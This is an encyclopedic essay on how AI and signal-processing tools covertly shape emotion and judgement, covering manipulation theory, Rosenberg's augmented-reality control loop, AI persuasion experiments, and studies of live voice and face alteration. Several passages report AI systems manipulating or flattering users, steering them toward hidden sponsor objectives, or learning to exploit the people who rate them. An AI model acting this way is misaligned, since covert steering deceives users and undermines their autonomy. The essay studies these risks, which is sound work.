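# Covert influence of medical and assistive AI on emotion and cognition

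## What hidden influence is and how an interface can exert it

Covert influence is a change in someone's feelings, attention, beliefs or behaviour whose cause or direction they do not notice. For example, when a cafeteria manager puts fruit at eye level and cake on a low shelf, some customers who would have taken cake take fruit. Nobody lied to them or removed an option, and a customer explaining the choice will probably mention appetite rather than the shelf.

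Machines can also exert hidden influence. Some AI systems now mediate what people hear, see, say, feel or decide. These include glasses that label the emotions on other people's faces, communication aids that finish a user's sentence, software that warns a doctor about a patient, brain stimulators, and chatbots that people turn to for support. Such a system can shift its user's mood or choices while doing the job the user wanted done. Someone who depends on it may also have no other view of the world to check it against.

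### Persuasion, nudges and manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define rational persuasion as influence through reasons that the other person can think about and evaluate, and coercion as narrowing a person's options until only one rational course remains. Both usually happen in the open. They define manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly influences another person's decision-making by targeting and exploiting its weak points. By "hidden" they mean that the target is not conscious of the influence and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Deception is one kind of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly. But a manipulator can also exploit desires, emotions or mental shortcuts without saying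 anything false.

A nudge, as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word, is a deliberate change to the setting in which people choose, made to influence what they choose. Susser and colleagues think that some nudges are manipulative and some are not. In their view, a nutrition label is not manipulative, because it is visible and helps people reflect. Arranging food on a cafeteria shelf to steer choices plausibly is, because it works outside awareness and relies on a bias, though they add that it may still be justified.

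Subliminal influence, which works through stimuli too brief or faint for conscious perception, is the popular picture of hidden influence and probably the least useful one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) calls the effectiveness of such tactics "almost certainly wildly exaggerated" in the popular imagination.

A well-known problem with the hidden-influence account is that people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Philosophers have therefore proposed other accounts. One treats manipulation as trickery that induces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, and another treats it as pressure that stops short of coercion. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave a medical example of pressure in which nothing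 is hidden: a physician makes it clear that a refusal will be upsetting, and the patient, still unconvinced, takes the drug to stay on good terms with the physician. Some writers try to save the hidden-influence view by requiring only that the intention be hidden. This version covers a friend who gives slanted advice, but not a teenager who openly nags for a phone.

So covert influence and manipulation overlap, but either can occur without the other. Open pressure can be manipulative, and a device can influence someone covertly even if nobody meant to exploit anything, which raises the question of intent.

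### Whether manipulation needs intent

Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition of manipulation. This suits human manipulators but is awkward to apply to a program whose designers did not intend to manipulate anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem and describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

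A system has an incentive to influence a person when changing that person raises the reward the system receives in training. Carroll and colleagues represent this with a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the system's decisions, the relevant variables in the world, and the utility that training optimises. The system has an incentive to control a variable X if a path runs from its decision, through X, to the utility. For example, at each step *t*, a program that recommends posts observes the user's state *sₜ*, shows a post *aₜ* and collects a reward *rₜ*. If training maximises the sum of the rewards, a path runs from today's post through tomorrow's user state to tomorrow's reward, so the program has an incentive to make the user easier to please. A system with limited data or weak training may never exploit this incentive.

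Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They do not claim that such a system has a mind, and they insist that its designers remain responsible. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is the hardest of the four criteria to define.

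Writers disagree most about intent. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks having an aim is enough if the manipulator is reckless about how to reach it. Kenton and colleagues, writing about language agents, leave intent out entirely. Carroll and colleagues see a problem either way. If the definition includes intent, it has to be measured, and there is no agreed method. One proposal compares an action with its alternatives under the system's own model of the world, but that model is not readily accessible in a language model. If the definition omits intent, a system that happens on covert and harmful behaviour once while trying random actions counts as a manipulator. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses a legal ban on techniques used "purposefully", also reads intent as a systematic pattern rather than chance. It accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that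 the proxy can backfire. A more recent definition, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), describes an AI system covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. It requires a concealed objective but leaves open who, if anyone, chose it.

The dispute over intent has limited importance for the person affected, because a low mood that results from a quirk of training is as real as one that somebody paid to cause. Intent matters more for assigning blame and choosing a remedy.

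### What a user can fail to notice

A user can miss the stimulus itself, such as a subliminal flash or an inaudibly small change to a voice. More often, the user notices the stimulus but misses its slant. For example, a patient told that an operation has a 90% survival rate may not consider that the surgeon could have described it as a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the survival rate. A user can also recognise both the stimulus and its slant but miss the effect, as when someone discounts advice from a source with an obvious vested interest but is still swayed by it without realising.

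Most of the evidence on AI systems concerns slant and effect. Users can see a suggested sentence, an alert in a patient's record or a chatbot's reply on the screen. A label that reads "you are talking to an AI" therefore tells them about the source, but not about the slant or how it is affecting them. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that a therapeutic chatbot could worsen a user's state over weeks or years even when the user knows it is a machine. This argument is legal rather than experimental, though Krook does cite a study by Shi and colleagues in which some users still took a chatbot for a person after the researchers had identified it as a chatbot. Asking people whether a system changed them does not establish whether it did, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, users may be mistaken about how the system works and the question itself can prompt a yes.

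### Routes and sources

An interface can alter what its user perceives. It may change the tone of a caller's voice, amplify one speaker over another, or put an emotional label on a stranger's face. The user then reacts to these altered perceptions as if they were accurate.

An interface can also supply the user's words. Predictive text and communication aids offer a phrase close to what the user meant, and accepting it takes less effort than composing another. When the user accepts it, the influence also reaches the listener, who hears something the user did not quite choose.

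A third route is advice to a decision-maker, such as a clinician looking at a risk score or a person asking a chatbot about their marriage. Advice can mislead through automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it, or through sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its advice worse.

Finally, a device can act on the brain directly, as deep brain stimulation does with electrical pulses from implanted electrodes. The patient gets no message to inspect or argue with, and the resulting mood or impulse feels like any other.

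Hidden influence may come from a sponsor or operator that wants something from the user. Krook worries about this in therapy chatbots, because the company seeks profit while the person seeks support. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites recent laboratory evidence from Shen and colleagues, who found that agents with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term changes in users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations.

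Training can also produce influence that no one intended, and Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, language models learn from human text, which contains plenty of manipulation they can imitate. Second, systems trained to maximize approval, clicks or watch time can do so by influencing the people who provide them. A recommender might draw users into a long video series because they will keep watching once they have spent hours on it. A language model might learn to sound authoritative because human raters approve of confident answers, including wrong ones. Evidence from deployed systems is suggestive at best. Recommender companies have had to lower the ranking of angry content and clickbait, which fits the idea that their algorithms had learned to exploit such material, but the way people produce and share content could explain part of the problem.

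Hidden influence can also come from simple error. Krook mentions a chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to a user with an eating disorder, which may have benefited nobody. Finally, an outside attacker may change a system's instructions, data or settings and so exploit the trust the user already had in it.

These can look identical to the user but need different remedies, because disclosure doesn't correct an error and better security doesn't remove a sponsor's influence.

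### Why medicine is a hard case

Antidepressants, psychotherapy and brain stimulators all aim to alter mood or behaviour. Looking for a change in the person that nothing else explains therefore fails to detect manipulation in medicine, because the treatment could explain the change.

Carroll and colleagues face the same difficulty with their harm axis. One could compare people with their earlier state, but people change anyway, often for the better. One could instead compare them with how they would have changed without the system, but that requires deciding what "without" means. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulative. By that standard, a program designed to order maths exercises so that students learn more is manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues reply that a person can meaningfully consent to influence, or even request it.

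Medical ethics also relies heavily on consent, and many hold that manipulation undermines its validity. But the consent has to cover the effect in question. Suppose a stimulator lifts a patient's mood. If the patient sought relief from depression, this is treatment. If the patient agreed to treatment for a tremor and nobody mentioned mood, the same lift is covert influence until someone points it out, even if the patient enjoys it. If the manufacturer had tuned the lift to win better satisfaction ratings, it might also count as manipulation. The electrical pulses could be the same in all three cases, which differ in their purpose and in what the patient knew and accepted.

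Every interface must put some option first, but that does not justify every reason for choosing the order. Defenders of nudges sometimes say that influence of this kind is unavoidable. A physician, for example, has to give either the survival rate or the fatality rate first, so they argue that the physician may as well choose the helpful order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door.

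Patients are also in a weak position to object. Krook stresses that therapy requires trust, and that trust and emotional dependence also make a person easy to exploit.

### Rosenberg's control loop

Louis Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, argues that wearable AI creates a new kind of risk because it can sense and respond at the same time. He compares it to a household thermostat. A thermometer measures the temperature, a controller checks it against a target and turns the heater on or off, and the cycle repeats. With wearable AI, a person takes the place of the house. Cameras, microphones, eye trackers or heart-rate monitors measure the wearer's reactions, and a generative AI system acts as the controller by changing what the wearer sees and hears. The target is an "influence objective", perhaps one that a sponsor has paid for.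 The system tries to influence the wearer, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats until it reaches the objective.

Rosenberg illustrates this with a man in a coffeehouse wearing augmented-reality glasses, which add computer-generated objects to his view of the room. While he looks away, the glasses add a simulated couple chatting at the next table. The system tracks his gaze and pupils to detect when he starts listening, and the couple then start talking about the car they have just bought. If he pays more attention when they mention the engine, they keep talking about it, and if his attention fades when they mention the sound system, they change the subject. He sees and hears everything they do but thinks he is overhearing other people's conversation.

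The complete loop is a conjecture, although its parts have been tried separately, some thoroughly and some hardly at all. Headsets such as the Apple Vision Pro and Meta Quest 3 already anchor virtual objects convincingly in a real room. Laboratory work at the US Air Force in the early 1990s found that a mismatch of as little as 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could spoil the illusion. The sensors also exist. Rosenberg asserts that they read interest and emotion accurately enough to guide the system, but he reports no experiment in which wearers mistook simulated people for real customers, or in which a system ran the whole loop, using gaze or pulse to pursue a sponsor's goal. The chapter relies largely on hypothetical scenarios, and one of its illustrations is a short film.

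The diagram also doesn't specify a purpose, so it fits a closed-loop medical device, which measures the patient's state and adjusts its own output, as well as it fits the coffeehouse. The important questions are who sets the target and whether the wearer knows it. Rosenberg wants regulators to ban real-time loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive impact, which would not affect most of these devices. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a health chatbot that keeps adjusting its tone until a reluctant patient agrees to take a medicine.

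### What open persuasion can do

The first step, imparting influence, has the best evidence, which comes from ordinary text conversations where the arguments were visible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Elite debaters, including world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

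In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus relative to the control group, and AI raised them by 21.3%.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This supports one of Rosenberg's secondary points, that an AI agent can overwhelm listeners with more facts than they can check. It also shows that AI can be more persuasive than experts without tracking the listener's pupils. Whether such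 sensing would make it much more persuasive is unknown.

Under Susser and colleagues' definition, this is mostly persuasion, because participants received reasons they could weigh. But it was not fully transparent, since the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. More troubling, participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. Influence is hard to classify as open when people can evaluate the reasons they are given in principle but not in practice.

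AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among those who answered again, and the researchers detected no effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. These were single conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers and small stakes. A communication aid or a support chatbot may talk with the same person every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

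## Voices and faces altered during a conversation

In the experiments on text persuasion, people could at least read the arguments that changed their minds. On a phone or video call, software can alter the speaker's tone of voice or the shape of their mouth without changing their words. The listener can't compare the result with the original and will usually assume the tone is the speaker's own.

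### How the software works

*DAVID* (Rachman, Liuni and colleagues, 2017) describes a free program of the same name that changes the emotional tone of a voice while someone is speaking. The program takes speech from a microphone, alters it, and plays it through headphones worn by the speaker or someone else.

The simplest change is to pitch. The program multiplies the speaker's pitch by a constant factor, 2^(*c*/1200), where *c* is the size of the shift in cents, or hundredths of a semitone (the step between neighbouring piano keys). The happy setting raises the pitch by 50 cents, so a 200-hertz voice becomes about 206 hertz, and the sad setting lowers it by 70 cents, to about 192. To shift the pitch, the program stores the last few milliseconds of sound and keeps varying how long it delays them, which squeezes or stretches the sound waves.

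The frightened setting adds vibrato, swinging the pitch up and down by as much as 40 cents about 8.5 times a second, with some random variation in speed. This imitates the tremor that cold, tiredness or anxiety can put into a voice, which *Even violins can cry* traces to involuntary movement of the vocal folds. The happy and frightened settings also bend the pitch at the start of each phrase, which the program marks when the loudness crosses a threshold. In the happy setting, the program then slides the pitch from 200 cents below normal to 140 above and lets it settle, all within half a second.

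The last ingredient is spectral shape, or how the sound's energy is spread between low and high frequencies. A filter can make a voice brighter by strengthening the high frequencies or darker by weakening them. Smiling has a more specific effect because it changes the shape and length of the vocal tract, which shifts its resonant frequencies. Software can imitate the sound of a smile by warping the spectrum in the same way.

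The program has to alter speech as it is spoken, which limits what it can do. On the equipment that Rachman and colleagues used, the whole process took 19.5 milliseconds, short enough for people to keep talking normally while hearing themselves. Real happy speech is often faster and rises in pitch at the end of a sentence, but a live program can't play speech faster than the speaker produces it, and it can't raise the end of a sentence without predicting where the sentence will end.

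Listeners recognised the altered emotions moderately well. People in France, Britain, Sweden and Japan heard a neutral sentence followed by an altered copy, and labelled the copy happy, sad, afraid, neutral or none of these. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With the alteration at full strength, French listeners were right 37% to 55% of the time, depending on the emotion, and Swedish listeners only 23% to 29%. After a correction for response habits, recognition was still above chance for every emotion in every language. Rachman and colleagues also warned listeners that a computer had altered some of the recordings and asked them to rate how natural each one sounded, on a scale up to 100. French listeners gave real emotional speech an average of 65, the sad setting 52, the happy setting 47 and the frightened setting 22. So a suspicious listener may accept the sad or happy voice as real,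 but probably not the frightened one.

To alter faces, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, used an algorithm that tracks the mouth and other features on live video. It reshapes these features according to a fixed model so that the person appears to smile slightly more or slightly less, then redraws texture and colour to match. It adds or subtracts the same amount of smile throughout the call, even while the person is talking or already smiling, and alters shy and polite smiles in the same way.

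The experiments on speakers, emergency calls and video dates used signal processing rather than autonomous AI. The researchers chose the emotion, its direction and its strength, and no program pursued a goal of its own, monitored the participant's reactions or changed tactics. The experiments are therefore evidence only about the half of Rosenberg's control loop that imparts influence.

### Hearing oneself sound happier or sadder

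Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states*, used the program DAVID to change how speakers sounded to themselves. According to Waseda University's *How do our own voices affect our emotional states?*, 112 Japanese participants read a short story aloud while listening to their own voices. The voices were unaltered for the first two minutes. DAVID then gradually made them sound happier, sadder or more afraid, reaching full strength at minute seven.

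Participants rated their emotions on the same questionnaire before and after reading. The World's *New research reveals how our own voice influences our moods* (2016) reports that the researchers did not tell participants that the questionnaire and the reading belonged to one experiment. This precaution matters because someone who has just heard themselves sounding cheerful can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for if they know the study is about mood.

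The great majority of participants did not realise that anyone had altered their voice. Those who heard a happier version of themselves still reported feeling more positive, and those who heard a sadder version reported feeling less positive. Aucouturier and colleagues also found the change in skin conductance, a measure of sweating that tracks arousal and is harder than self-reported mood for participants to adjust to please an experimenter.

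The researchers explain this with self-perception theory, the idea that people infer their own feelings partly from the same outward signs they would use to judge someone else's. A speaker who hears a cheerful voice and takes it for their own would conclude that they must be fairly cheerful. A simpler explanation is that a cheerful voice cheers people up no matter whose it is. The experiment couldn't distinguish between the two because only 14% of participants detected the change, too few to compare with the rest.

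Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*, tried to separate them by making the voice changes easier to notice. Their 48 participants read 36 short scenarios aloud, such as receiving good or bad news, and described how they would feel in each. The software made the voice happier in a third of the scenarios, sadder in a third, and left it unaltered in the rest. It switched every four scenarios instead of increasing the change gradually over several minutes. At the end, an experimenter asked increasingly pointed questions. Seventeen people, or 35%, had noticed something wrong with their voice.

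Among the 31 who had not, the happy voice raised ratings of how positive they would feel, compared with the unaltered voice (d = 0.51), but it made no detectable difference among the 17 who had. Both groups heard the same cheerful sounds, so this fits self-perception better than simple contagion.

Goupil and colleagues then looked for people who had detected the change without knowing it. Speakers often correct their pitch automatically when it sounds wrong to them, for example by speaking lower if headphones play their voice back too high. Of the 31 people who reported noticing nothing, 15 compensated in roughly this way. The happy voice affected positivity only where speakers had not compensated. A person can therefore truthfully say that their voice sounded fine even though their speech shows that they unconsciously detected the change.

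These results support the original finding only for the happy voice. The sad voice did not lower positivity compared with the unaltered one (d = 0.07), but it did lower people's confidence in their answers. Both altered voices raised ratings of arousal, which suggests that some of the effect came from hearing anything unusual. The claim that noticing cancels the effect is secure only for positivity. For confidence and arousal, there was no statistically reliable difference between people who noticed and people who did not. Participants were also not assigned to notice, so those who did may have been more attentive or less suggestible to begin with.

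The two studies also measured different things, since the first asked people about their present mood and the second asked how they would feel in an imagined situation. Three of the second study's four authors had worked on the first, so the second study is a useful extension rather than an independent replication.

### Changing how someone else comes across

Boidron, Boudenia and colleagues (2016), in *Emergency medical triage decisions are swayed by computer-manipulated cues of physical dominance*, tested whether the sound of a caller's voice affects who gets an ambulance. The participants were 34 physicians and 50 operators without medical training, all experienced in handling real emergency calls at the University Hospital of Dijon. Each took a simulated call from a father whose feverish two-year-old had just had a convulsion but now seemed well. Three physicians who reviewed the script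 agreed that the case was not serious and did not need an emergency ambulance.

An actor recorded 78 sentences for the part of the father. Before the call, the researchers made two copies, one a semitone lower and one a semitone higher, and adjusted the spacing of the voice's resonances by 6% so that the lower voice seemed to come from a bigger man. During the call, a hidden experimenter picked the best recorded answer to each of the dispatcher's questions, which let the dispatcher talk freely. Neither the experimenter nor the dispatcher knew about the change to the voice.

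Physicians sent a high-priority vehicle in 88% of calls from the deeper voice and 41% of calls from the higher one. The published test statistic is consistent with 15 of 17 physicians versus 7 of 17. The difference is large but based on few people, and a simple 95% interval for it runs from about 19 to 75 percentage points. Operators sent high-priority vehicles at nearly the same rate for both voices, 29% and 25%.

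The physicians rated the deeper-voiced father's case as a greater medical emergency (8.4 against 6.7 on a ten-point scale, d = 0.76), although the facts were identical. Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier (2022), in *The shallow of your smile*, later wrote that the doctors wrongly attributed their decision to a more urgent case rather than to the patient's voice. This is a natural reading, but it goes slightly beyond the measurements, because Boidron and colleagues report no awareness check and no question about why participants chose a particular vehicle. The physicians also rated urgency after the call, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

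The physicians registered the difference in the voice at some level. The questionnaire asked whether the caller would probably win a fistfight with the average hospital worker, and both physicians and operators agreed more strongly when they had heard the deeper voice. The physicians apparently did not notice that the voice affected their judgement. Boidron and colleagues suspect that the physicians felt bullied, but they found no effect on ratings of legal risk, which counts against the idea that the physicians were deliberately avoiding trouble. They suggest that physicians were more susceptible than operators because physicians expect to treat the patient afterwards and so care more about the relationship. The experiment did not test this explanation. The result makes it hard to assume that medical training protects against this kind of influence.

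In the video-date experiment, Arias-Sarah and colleagues altered both people's faces live during unscripted conversation. They recruited 31 single heterosexual people aged 20 to 27 for four four-minute video dates each. One person failed to turn up, which left 60 dates. The software strengthened both people's smiles, weakened both, or strengthened one and weakened the other. Participants saw their partner's altered face but never their own. Before each date they rated their partner from a photograph, and afterwards they answered the same questions about the date itself.

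Participants thought their partner liked them more when the software increased the partner's smile. They most wanted to see the partner again when it increased both people's smiles, and clearly more than when it increased one smile and decreased the other (d above 0.55). Participants could not see their own altered face, so it presumably influenced them through the partner's behaviour, but the researchers could not say how.

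More smiling was not simply better. Participants rated conversations in which both smiles went down as better than mismatched ones, and they matched each other's expressions more closely over time when both smiles went down than when both went up. Several other results were null:

- Participants did not reliably rate partners with raised smiles as smiling more.
- The altered smiles did not spread to participants' own faces through mimicry.
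- A partner's smile had no reliable effect by itself on the rated quality of the conversation, and its effect on attraction was borderline (p = 0.05).
- Vocal pitch did not change, although men's voices shifted in resonance when they spoke to women with raised smiles.

These null results rule out very little, because the study had only 31 participants and was planned to detect a medium-sized effect. It could easily have missed a small one. It also included no dates with unaltered faces, so it can show how raised smiles compare with lowered ones, but not whether raising a smile works better than leaving it alone.

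The awareness check was fairly demanding. Arias-Sarah and colleagues first asked participants about sound and picture quality, then whether the video link had let people make a fair impression. Finally they said that software had changed the smiles in some randomly chosen conversations, and asked participants whether theirs was among them. They concluded from the answers, written comments and transcripts of all the dates that nobody had consciously noticed. The last question arguably gave a mildly suspicious person an easy way to say no, because it described many conversations as perfectly natural when none were. At the end, the team told participants the truth and explained that they could blame the software for anything uncomfortable that had happened.

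### What people find acceptable

Guerouaou and colleagues asked 303 French residents, most of them university students, to judge an imaginary voice-changing device called MyVoicePlus. The researchers told participants that a French start-up was considering selling the device and that their answers would influence the company's decision. Each participant rated 12 scenarios from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 9 (totally acceptable). A doctor prescribed the device to treat a problem in half of the scenarios, and a life coach recommended it in the rest, for example to help a waiter earn bigger tips.

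When everyone involved knew about the device, people were comfortable with it (6.49 on average), and slightly more comfortable when a doctor had prescribed it (6.7) than when a coach had suggested it (6.2). They preferred reducing anxiety or anger to adding a smile. They also preferred changing how the user sounded to others over changing what the user heard. The researchers link this second preference to worry about having one's real experience distorted.

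Ratings differed much more on the questions about secrecy. Participants found it acceptable for a user to hide the device from the people they talk to if hiding it made it work better (6.08), but rejected a doctor or coach hiding the voice change from the user for the same reason (3.3). It made no difference whether the user in the scenario was the participant or a stranger.

The respondents would mostly forgive a patient who secretly alters their own voice to sound calmer, but not a doctor who secretly makes a patient sound calmer. Their average answer over a dozen scenarios doesn't show whether they would forgive a father who deepens his voice to get an ambulance. Guerouaou and colleagues give this case as an example of a problematic use, because it takes resources from more urgent patients, and they concede that people may judge differently when resources are limited. Responses from people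 who only read about a device are also weak evidence of how they would react to discovering that a friend has been using one.

The paper's affiliations include a company, Alta Voce SAS of Houilles, France. This matters because the paper concludes that there is currently "no social obstacle to the massive deployment" of such technologies in Western societies, which is a strong claim to base on a sample of young, educated people in one country. Commercial bias is less of a concern for the figure of 3.3, since that is the result a seller would like least.

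### Therapy, speech loss and call centres

Researchers proposed medical uses from the start. In a university press release carried by Medical Xpress (2016), Katsumi Watanabe, a co-author of the original experiment on speakers, suggested that people with mood disorders might retell emotional memories in a modified tone of voice. In one scenario from the French survey, a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder describes the traumatic event while hearing their own voice made less anxious. In another, a depressed patient uses the device to sound more enthusiastic to family and friends. The mood changes in the laboratory are not evidence that any of these uses would relieve an illness.

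In the trauma scenario, a patient must know about the voice alteration to consent properly, but in Goupil and colleagues' experiment the happy voice raised people's ratings only if they had not noticed the change. Perhaps the effect persists if patients know in general terms that a voice will be altered, and disappears only if they notice the alteration as it happens. The experiment did not test this, because none of its participants knew beforehand. If secrecy is necessary, a clinician would have to hide the alteration from the patient, the one practice that survey respondents firmly rejected.

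Altering a voice is easier to justify when the speaker has lost their natural speech. Guerouaou and colleagues mention patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually destroys muscle control, who rely on assistive voice technology and cannot easily express emotion. A smiling tone could let these patients sound as pleased as they are, provided that they choose it themselves. If the software chooses the tone, the listener may hear a feeling that the patient does not have, and the patient may be unable to correct it quickly.

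Call-centre software could make a tired operator's voice sound fresher so that callers become less aggressive, or soften an angry customer's voice so that the operator finds it less wearing. Guerouaou and colleagues discuss the first use as a possible benefit and presented the second to their participants as a scenario. Related tools had reached the public by 2022. The paper cites interviewing.io, a hiring service that disguised candidates' voices to reduce discrimination, and smile filters on the video platform TikTok. These examples show that companies will deploy live alteration of voices and faces, but not that altering voices in call centres has the effects its supporters hope for.

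Softening a customer's anger about a late parcel probably does the customer little harm. On a medical line, the same filter could remove fear or pain from a caller's voice, which is sometimes a clue to how ill they are, and a nurse who hears the calmer version may ask fewer questions. The Dijon experiment gives some reason for concern, since a change of one semitone each way was enough to alter what physicians sent, but it tested dominance, not distress. An operator who knows that the filter is running can at least allow for it or switch it off, but the caller hears only their own unaltered voice and cannot know that the person deciding on their case hears a calmer one.

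## Aids that interpret or filter what the wearer sees and hears

An assistive device can change how its wearer responds to other people's faces and voices without altering the faces or voices themselves. Smart glasses can name the emotion on a face, a headset can draw the eye to one part of a scene, and a hearing aid can turn one voice up and another down.

### Glasses that name emotions

The best-known trial of emotion-reading glasses, *Effect of Wearable Digital Intervention for Improving Socialization in Children With Autism* (Voss, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019), tested Superpower Glass, a program for Google Glass. Autistic children wore these smart glasses, which are no longer sold, at home. The software detected facial expressions and responded with social cues meant to encourage the children to look at faces and recognise emotions.

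The 71 children were aged 6 to 12, and all were already receiving applied behaviour analysis, a common therapy for autism. The researchers randomly assigned 40 of them to use the glasses as well and asked their families to hold four 20-minute sessions a week for six weeks. The other 31 continued with therapy alone. The children with glasses gained 4.58 points more on the socialisation part of the Vineland scale, a standard measure of everyday skills (p = 0.005). The reported uncertainty implies a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 7.8 points. Three other social measures also improved more in the glasses group, but none of these differences met the stricter threshold (p = 0.0125) that the researchers used because they were testing four outcomes.

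The comparison group had nothing in place of the sessions, so some of the benefit may have come from spending an extra 80 minutes a week with the family and a new device. Families also knew whether they had the glasses, and the Vineland scale relies largely on caregivers' reports. Voss and colleagues leave open whether the children improved by facing people more, by recognising emotions better, or both.

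Two smaller studies of the same glasses bear on that question. In *Toward Continuous Social Phenotyping*, 16 autistic and 17 other children wore an early prototype while naming the emotions of standardised faces on a screen. The groups differed only slightly in accuracy but noticeably in the pattern of their answers. In *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, 12 of 14 families said their child had begun to make more eye contact. Both results fit the idea that the glasses mainly got children to look at people. But the home study had no control group, and children who kept the glasses longer did not improve reliably more. A few sessions may be enough, or something other than the glasses may have caused the change.

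*Second Version of Google Glass as a Wearable Socio-Affective Aid* describes a usability test of another set of Google Glass apps, in which eight children tried the glasses and none reported feeling stressed. According to its record on Syfrah, a much larger trial started in October 2025, aims to enrol 1,000 participants, and tests GuessWhat, a free phone app that includes charades and an emotion-guessing game.

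All this research is about whether children benefit. It doesn't test what a child would learn from slanted labels, and the closest evidence on that comes from studies of adults judging faces on a computer screen.

### How a small bias grows

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, passed a small human bias through an AI system and then tested whether other people picked it up. First, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending sad and happy photographs of the same person in 50 steps, so they knew the right answer. Exactly half the arrays were sadder.

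Bias here means the share of "more sad" answers minus 0.5. People answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 0.03. Most of this bias came from the first block of trials, when the share was 57%, and the share fell to about 52% in later blocks.

The researchers then trained a convolutional neural network, a type of program often used to recognise images, on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were again sadder, it classified 65% as "more sad", a bias of 15 percentage points compared with 3 in the answers it was trained on.

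It grew because the network was learning to predict people's noisy answers, only 63% of which were correct. In the extreme case, the training labels have nothing to do with the faces, but 53% of them happen to be "more sad". A network that answers "more sad" with probability *q* will then match the labels 0.53*q* + 0.47(1 − *q*) of the time, which equals 0.47 + 0.06*q*. That is highest when *q* = 1, so the network does best by always answering "more sad". If the labels are accurate, the network does better by following the faces. Human answers fall between these two cases, and the slight preference for "more sad" can determine the network's answer when the faces give little guidance.

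Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by changing the labels. With correct labels, the network was 96% accurate and had a bias of 1 point. When they switched 3% of the correct labels to "more sad", the bias was 3 points, no larger than in the labels. With random labels that had the same 3-point tilt, the network classified every array as "more sad". Emotion-reading products plausibly face this risk, because a photograph of a real face has no verified correct label and developers often rely on people's opinions of what it shows.

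In the last step, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone and then 300 more with the biased network as a partner. On each of the 300 shared trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. They changed their answer on 33% of the trials where the network disagreed. In a separate experiment without a partner, people changed 4% of their answers.

More importantly, people's first answers shifted, even though they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that array. The rate of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% when people worked alone to 56.3% with the network (d = 0.84). With the network, it rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. People had therefore learned the network's slant and were applying it to new faces, not just copying the answer on the screen.

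### Why human partners had less effect

Glickman and Sharot also ran the chain with people in place of the network. Participants who studied other people's answers and then judged new arrays said "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not reliably different from the original 53%. When another group had these participants as partners, that group's own first answers did not drift.

There were two possible reasons. The network's answers were more slanted, and participants may have trusted it more because it was an AI. To separate these effects, the researchers swapped the descriptions, telling some people that the network was a person and others that human answers came from an AI.

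| Source of the answers | What participants thought it was | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11% | 0.9 points (not reliable) |

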